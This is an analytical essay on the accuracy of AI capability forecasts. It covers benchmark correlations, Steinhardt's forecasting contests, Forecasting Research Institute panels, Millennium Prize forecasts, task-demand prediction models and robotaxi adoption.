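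Other analyses also find a strong general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one that accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones, so a benchmark's category helps only a little in predicting which models will do well on it. A second, borderline dimension in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* seems to separate models that are good at working as agents but bad at vision and mathematics, a combination that matches no human faculty.

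Newer models beat older ones at almost everything, and Epoch AI warns that this inflates correlations between benchmarks that span many years. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) adjusted for this by subtracting the improvement expected from each model's release date. Among 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, the general factor's share fell from 90% to 77%, so time explains only part of the correlations. On a slightly different set of benchmarks, the share was 92% for models released from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64% for those released from September 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared. The 64% figure rests on only four models, and Krakauer calls such results provisional.

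After removing the general factor, Krakauer found that competition mathematics correlated with graduate-level science questions (0.59) and school arithmetic problems correlated with programming (0.53). Under the human theory, the two kinds of mathematics would group together. Krakauer treats the negative correlations between the two groups as important, but removing a common factor from five tests pushes the average remaining correlation towards −0.25 anyway, and Krakauer's average was −0.24.

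A strong general factor describes how models differ from one another, not how they compare with people, so it doesn't support the assumption that abilities arrive together. Suppose three models score 80%, 85% and 90% on an essay test and 5%, 10% and 15% on a dishwasher test. The scores on the two tests are perfectly correlated, but all three models fail most of the dishwasher test, even though they may write as well as a student.

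Krakauer points out that psychologists use "general intelligence" for the correlations between abilities, not for how many abilities someone has. That distinction matters for the 2025 definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by Hendrycks and colleagues, which uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll abilities to compare models with a well-educated adult. A total score also doesn't show how abilities are distributed. GPT-5's 57% could in principle describe a system that is mediocre in every domain or one that is excellent in some and hopeless in others, and an employer would use the two very differently.

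*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) raises the more basic objection that the theory is about human cognition. It still recommends starting from the theory because psychologists have tested it thoroughly, but accepts that reasoning may have a different place among an LLM's abilities. Ilić and Gignac's failed model is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

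Despite these objections, the definition's list of human abilities is a sensible checklist for judging whether a machine can do what an educated adult can, however the machine's own abilities are organised. But the list can't be used to predict which of the missing abilities will come next.

### Other explanations for the errors

Many forecasters could have gone wrong without any theory of the mind, by assuming that future programs would resemble current ones. Hut judged Go programs by how quickly a beginner could overtake them. Levesque and his colleagues had seen programs do little better than chance on Winograd's puzzles. The same assumption would also explain why Moravec dismissed neural networks as a fad before they transformed computer vision. The folk theory doesn't explain that mistake, because recognising a chair feels neither difficult nor distinctively human.

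Extrapolation explains less well the predictions that people made after the technology had changed. The critics who said LLMs would never write high-quality poetry were already discussing the new technology, and they accepted that it might match people at other kinds of text.

Frey and Osborne's 2013 study offers the best comparison of the two explanations because it contains two conflicting forecasts about software engineering. The optimistic forecast, based on how much code was available to learn from, has held up much better than the low probability of automation they derived from ratings of human abilities. They knew about machine learning when they made both forecasts, so ignorance of the technology cannot explain the difference. But the comparison covers only one occupation, and the low probability came from a statistical model rather than a direct judgement about developers.

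Selective memory could make forecasters look more pessimistic than they were. The 2016 survey helps check for this because Grace and colleagues chose its tasks before anyone knew the outcomes. Levermore's count in early 2023 was close to what the forecasts implied, so this sample shows no general tendency to underestimate machines. The errors still followed a pattern, since most of the surprises involved producing text or code.

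Forecasters were often too optimistic as well, which cannot be explained by people always underestimating machines. In a 2012 study of 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, Armstrong and Sotala found that the most common answer was 15 to 25 years away, no matter when the prediction was made. Experts' predictions contradicted one another and were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from predictions that had already failed.

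The folk theory can explain some of the optimism. It leads people to predict too early a date for machines to do work that feels simple, such as folding laundry, sorting parts or cleaning houses, and too late a date for work that feels deeply human. But it does not explain why Turing expected machines to converse convincingly by 2000, or why Simon expected a computer to write music that critics valued by 1967, because under that theory, both abilities belong only to people.

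People also changed their standards after machines succeeded. Hofstadter had once linked championship chess to general intelligence, but after Deep Blue won he said its victory revealed nothing about how Kasparov thought. Some writers who learned that they had preferred a machine's prose decided that the purpose of writing was in the process and the intention behind it. Enthusiasts, by contrast, lower standards, as when contest organisers declared that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test.

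Changing the standard is sometimes justified. Interrogators in Jones and Bergen's Turing test mostly made small talk, so it is reasonable to conclude that passing requires less intelligence than Turing thought. A critic who says this should name a better test before a machine passes it, because otherwise no result could count against the critic's view.

People's reactions to strange mistakes may encourage such shifts. In a field experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, about 900 current or expectant parents read a chatbot's useless answers to parenting questions. Some saw mistakes a person might make, such as answering a question about car-seat brands with advice on where to install the seat. Others saw equally useless but odder answers. Afterwards, 49% of the first group and 39% of the second chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles. Similarly, someone who sees an AI pass a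 business exam and then miscount the letters in "strawberry" may decide that the exam never required intelligence.

Shifting standards help explain why people whose forecast failed make the same forecast about the next task. But shifting standards cannot explain the original error when the standard was fixed in advance, as it was for the Putnam competition.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

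A fair historical test would start with every dated forecast from a given set of journals and newspapers, collected before anyone checked the outcomes. For each forecast *i*, let *E* be the predicted year minus the year in which a machine met the original standard, so a positive number means that the forecaster was too pessimistic. People who don't know the outcomes would rate how distinctively human the task feels, *H*. Specialists would set *M* to 1 if success depended on a method that was not yet in use when the forecaster wrote, and to 0 otherwise. Researchers could then estimate:

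$$E_i = \alpha + \beta H_i + \gamma M_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here α is the starting level of error and ε is the error the other terms don't explain. If folk theories distorted the forecasts, β should be positive even after allowing for new methods. If forecasters only extrapolated, γ should be positive and β close to zero. If selective memory explains the pattern, famous forecasts should be much more pessimistic than the whole collection. Rescoring everything by today's standards would show how much shifting standards matter.

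The researchers would also have to include tasks that no machine has done yet, counting each overdue forecast as too early by at least the number of years since its predicted date. Leaving these tasks out would remove some of the most over-optimistic predictions, such as Moravec's forecast of robots that cook gourmet meals.

Even a complete archive might not show which explanation is right, because the tasks that felt most human were often the ones for which nobody could write rules. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask AI specialists when a machine will write a screenplay that a major studio buys, telling half of them that the film is about grief and the other half that it is about a bank robbery. The length, the buyer and the available technology would be the same, and a machine could learn from plenty of existing scripts of both kinds. If the specialists gave a much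 later date for the film about grief, extrapolation from current methods would be a poor explanation for the difference.

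## Forecasting habits that should change

Forecasters can guard against folk theories of the mind without first settling how much those theories distorted earlier predictions. Many of the old mistakes came from vague claims, unstated conditions or guesses about one ability based on another, and each of these has a fairly simple remedy. The remedies make forecasts easier to check, but they may not make them more accurate, because people who followed several of them after 2020 still underestimated AI.

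### Rewriting a vague forecast

Take the claim that "creative occupations are unlikely to be automated in the next decades", which is roughly what Frey and Osborne wrote in 2013. Nobody can score it without deciding which occupations count, what a machine would have to do, and how unlikely "unlikely" is. A forecaster could replace it with three questions about tasks, standards and dates:

1. Before 2031, will an AI system write short stories that a panel of fiction editors, reading blind, prefers at least half the time to stories that published authors wrote from the same briefs?
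2. Before 2031, will an AI agent match the human professional on at least 80% of the Remote Labor Index projects, for less than the client paid?
3. In May 2035, will the United States have at least 30% fewer graphic designers than in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics?

AI might write excellent stories and still fail at most freelance projects, or it might complete the projects while firms go on hiring designers.

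Suppose one person gives an event a 10% chance and another gives it 40%. Both think it unlikely, but their Brier scores differ a great deal if it happens:

| | Forecast of 10% | Forecast of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| The event happens | (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 | (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 |
| It does not happen | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 | (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16 |

A single result doesn't show which person judged better. If *p* is the share of such events that happen, the two forecasts earn the same average score when

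$$0.81p + 0.01(1-p) = 0.36p + 0.16(1-p)$$

which gives *p* = 0.25. Over many questions, the person who says 40% does better only if more than a quarter of the events happen.

Writing precise forecasting questions takes practice. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who answer monthly questions about AI for the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). One question asked what percentage of classroom time American pupils would spend with AI teaching tools. The researchers had to drop it from their analysis because forecasters had read it in opposite ways.

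### Conditions, data and checks

Anyone who thinks AI cannot do something should name the development that would change their mind. Bar-Hillel's more careful forecast about translation applied only to machines that could not learn, so later readers could tell when it no longer applied. Frey and Osborne's phrase "in the absence of major breakthroughs" gave readers no way to tell.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest some triggers of this kind in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND. They think planners who assume that very capable AI is far off should reconsider once AI can complete several-week software projects on its own or has substantially automated more than half of AI research.

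Forecasters can find the right condition by asking what a machine would need rather than what the task demands of a person. They can ask where the training examples would come from, whether a program could check the result or people would have to judge it, how much computing power it would take, and whether the work would cost more than paying someone. FRI's panel uses a sensible standard for cost. It counts an ability as achieved only if the computing costs no more than a professional's pay for the same time and the system is typically at least as reliable as the professional.

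Frey and Osborne's data-based forecast about software is the best historical support for asking such questions, but it concerns only one occupation. Forecasting contests held since 2021 provide more evidence, but it is mixed.

### Steinhardt's contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor, commissioned forecasts of AI scores on several benchmarks through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accuracy. The best-known benchmarks were MATH, which consists of mathematics contest problems compiled by his group, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exams ranging from high-school to postgraduate level. The questions had exact dates and measures, and the forecasters knew the current scores.

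The forecasters were still badly wrong. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports that the best system scored 6.9% on MATH when the contest began, and that forecasters expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022. The actual score was 50.3%, published in a new paper that day. The forecasters had not expected AI to pass 50% until 2025. On MMLU they predicted 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Only one benchmark, which tested whether vision systems could resist images designed to fool them, improved more slowly than forecast.

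Steinhardt was surprised by how high the MATH forecasts were. He also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record. Samotsvety gave AI only about a one-in-four chance of scoring above 50.3% by 2026.

Extrapolating from earlier MATH scores could not have helped much, because researchers had tested very few systems on it. One reader suggested looking instead at how quickly scores had risen on other new benchmarks. On LAMBADA, a language test, scores rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The reader chose that example after seeing the MATH result, but the method is sound and would have justified a much wider range of possible scores.

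In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for the following June. He listed the changes that might raise the MATH score, such as larger models and better ways to get them to reason in steps, and estimated how much each could add. He could easily imagine a total gain of 14 percentage points. The actual gain was a few points larger and brought the score to 69.6%. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he calculates that the outcomes fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, so neither surprised him much. The crowd on Metaculus did slightly better.

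Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH that year, but the MMLU result again fell far outside the range they had predicted. They had answered the same question as Steinhardt, a month after he did and with more information, so a concrete question was not enough to ensure a good forecast. His list of causes may explain part of the difference between his forecast and theirs, although he forgot to include that newer models would train on more data as well as being larger. He also points out that two results prove little.

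The contest also shows why a forecasting question should specify which tools a system may use. Shortly after Steinhardt's forecasts closed, GPT-4 reached 84.3% on MATH using a tool that ran code. That result would not have counted, because the rules barred calculators.

### Superforecasters and simple trends

In 2022 FRI ran a larger tournament with 169 participants. Some were specialists, and others were *superforecasters*, people with excellent records of predicting world events. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to what then happened in AI:

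| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These questions were also concrete. Knowing the field helped, but even the specialists thought most of these outcomes improbable.

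The same people were too optimistic about green technology. They expected machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air by 2024 than they actually removed, and hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. Forecasters therefore can't correct their errors about AI by expecting all technology to advance faster.

Across the 38 questions that FRI could score, individual participants did not beat a program that assumed nothing would change or one that continued the current trend. This is a good reason to begin with the trend, but not to rely on it alone. FRI explains that the programs did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, and MATH scores were neither. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts, but even the median did not clearly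 beat the trend.

### Who decides that a problem is solved?

Between August and September 2025, FRI asked its expert panel whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median probabilities from 277 experts were 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. About a year later, OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November 2026.

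The experts seem to have underestimated AI again, although the question's resolution criteria complicate that conclusion. The question resolves "yes" only if there are credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, that AI or people with substantial AI help have found a solution. If people found it with AI help, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that the AI's contribution was original and important, and that the solution would probably have been impossible without it.

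In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Reynolds interviewed Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel. Mayland noticed that the institute waits at least two years after publication, and requires general acceptance among mathematicians, before it awards its prize. He therefore gave only a 2% chance for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

In December 2026 the Clay Institute called the Riemann proof historic but withheld the $1 million prize, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026). The institute said formal verification is not enough, because mathematicians must also understand the proof and broadly accept it. Even if a journal had published the proof on the day of its release, the prize's two-year waiting period would last until late 2028.

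So the 2027 question could be resolved either way. Mayland took "solved" to mean that the institute's conditions had been met, which makes the answer "no". But the written criterion mentions only a report that someone has found a solution, and a sympathetic judge might decide that the institute's statement is close enough. The median expert's forecast of 10% has a Brier score of 0.01 if the answer is "no" and 0.81 if it is "yes". For Mayland's 2%, the scores are almost zero and 0.96.

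A stricter Metaculus question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), requires that the AI was "operating independently" and that a peer-reviewed journal published the result. The Riemann proof would probably not qualify because of Alpöge's guidance. When 17 people had answered the question, their median date was December 2035.

The FRI panel is more informative than the 2016 survey because its experts also explained their answers. Those who gave low probabilities often wrote that the problems needed "deep conceptual breakthroughs" or "truly out of the box thinking", and some said that pattern matching would never amount to "the deep creativity required". Those who gave high probabilities tended to point out that mathematics has a clear structure and verifiable results. Most thought that better LLMs would be enough when combined with tools such as Lean and human collaborators,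 which is close to how Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.

This is some of the best evidence for asking about verifiers instead of faculties, because the experts wrote down their reasons before anyone knew the outcome. However, the summary omits how many people gave each reason, and some of those with low forecasts were correctly applying the institute's rules. Many with high forecasts relied on Demis Hassabis's January 2025 statement that DeepMind was close to solving one of the problems. OpenAI solved one first, so these forecasters may have been right for a poor reason.

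Publishing and scoring forecasts doesn't prevent such errors either, but it exposes them sooner. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) checks ten predictions from mid-January with five months left before they were due. By early March, the forecast for the length of software tasks that AI could complete half the time already looked too conservative. The author had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. The author later decided that this prediction was wrong, then found the result more ambiguous than it had seemed.

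### Predicting success from a task's demands

FRI also asked its panel which of three scenarios the world will most resemble at the end of 2030. Each scenario combines very different abilities. Under "slow progress", household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes, with occasional help, while real scientific breakthroughs still come almost entirely from human-run laboratories. Under "rapid progress", AI writes prize-worthy novels and invents revolutionary materials, and robots fix the plumbing. On average, experts gave the slow scenario a 28% chance and the rapid one 23%.

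By late 2026, AI had already passed the slow scenario in mathematics, but robots could not yet reliably load a dishwasher. Murphy and colleagues recognized that abilities might advance at different speeds, and asked people to choose the scenario that matched best overall. But an answer of "moderate" could then describe a world where everything has advanced moderately or one where AI has advanced much further in mathematics than in housework.

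A more precise approach predicts success from the features of each task. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving cars that all have an average performance of 62.5%. One car's performance depends mainly on how winding the road is, and another's depends mainly on fog. Passengers who know the route and the weather can predict how well either of these cars will do, which they could not do from the average alone. Two of the other cars fail in no simple pattern, so they are harder to use safely despite having the same average.

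The same idea can be applied to office work. Suppose researchers rate how many instructions a task requires someone to keep in mind, *d*, and use a model's past results to estimate its ability, *a*, on the same scale. As in item response theory, its chance of success depends on the gap between the two:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-d)}}$$

A model with an ability of 3 would have an 88% chance of succeeding at a task rated 1, 50% at a task rated 3, and 12% at a task rated 5. Researchers could rate other demands separately, such as the difficulty of the code or the number of messages that arrive partway through, without having to decide whether the task called for "intelligence". Separate ratings would suit the agents in *OSWorld 2.0*, which were better at writing code than at keeping track of instructions.

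In 2022, Zhou and colleagues explored one practical use, deciding when to trust an LLM to put messy data into a standard format. A second program predicts whether the LLM's output will be correct, and the team uses the LLM only when the program predicts that it will be.

Such methods work best for systems that already exist. Forecasting what AI will do in 2030 also requires predicting how quickly *a* will rise, which Hypermind's forecasters got wrong. And if people rate a task's demands by how hard it feels to them, they repeat Frey and Osborne's error with manual dexterity. Researchers therefore need to test whether the ratings predict failures by models, and on tasks, that weren't used to design the ratings.

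### Capability and adoption

Even a perfect forecast of what AI can do would not show how soon people will use it. Mayland compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges, because new abilities build up while companies deal with factories, cities and regulations.

He applied this to a question about robotaxis. FRI estimated that cars needing no human intervention, at least in the places where they operate, provided 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. Mayland assumed that the share would double every year:

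$$0.27\% \times 2^3 \approx 2.2\%\ \text{in 2027} \qquad\qquad 0.27\% \times 2^6 \approx 17.3\%\ \text{in 2030}$$

The median expert forecast a similar share for 2030 (20%) but a much higher one for 2027 (7.3%). FRI put the national total at about 13.6 million trips a day, so 7.3% would be nearly a million trips and 2.2% would be about 300,000. Waymo provides about 51,000 a day in California. That figure excludes its other cities and its competitors, but a million a day in 2027 still looks very unlikely. The panel may therefore have underestimated AI in mathematics and overestimated it in driving.

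### Should we forecast capabilities at all?

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Arvind Narayanan argues that people put too much effort into predicting breakthroughs, because new technology spreads slowly enough for society to adapt after it appears. Electric power took 40 years to replace steam in factories. Waymo began testing cars on public roads more than 15 years ago, and there was little reason to doubt that driverless cars would one day work. Governments could have spent those years deciding how to compensate drivers who lost their jobs. Instead, he writes, people are only now reacting, sometimes by trying to ban the cars.

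His criticism is fair about driving, where a more accurate forecast would have made little difference to governments that were not preparing anyway. But his advice also depends on a forecast that adoption will remain slow. A robotaxi company has to buy cars and enter one city at a time, whereas a software company can give a new model to all its customers at once.

Sarma and colleagues point out that some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expect artificial general intelligence within one to four years, meaning systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. If these forecasters are right, governments would have to prepare very quickly and might not be ready in time. Sarma and colleagues see the forecast as a reason for urgency, whether or not it comes true.

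They also suggest a way to decide how much weight to give a capability forecast. Programmes for displaced workers can respond to job losses as they happen, so Narayanan's advice suits them fairly well. Security measures should respond to what AI can do, because an attacker can use a new ability without waiting for anyone else to adopt it.

Sarma and colleagues would treat forecasts as scenarios in longer-term planning. They think governments should prepare for rapid advances in AI without first agreeing on how likely they are, as defence planners do for a serious attack. This works well for cheap preparations, such as drafting an emergency plan, but whether an expensive one is worth paying for could depend on whether the advances have a 10% or a 40% chance of happening.
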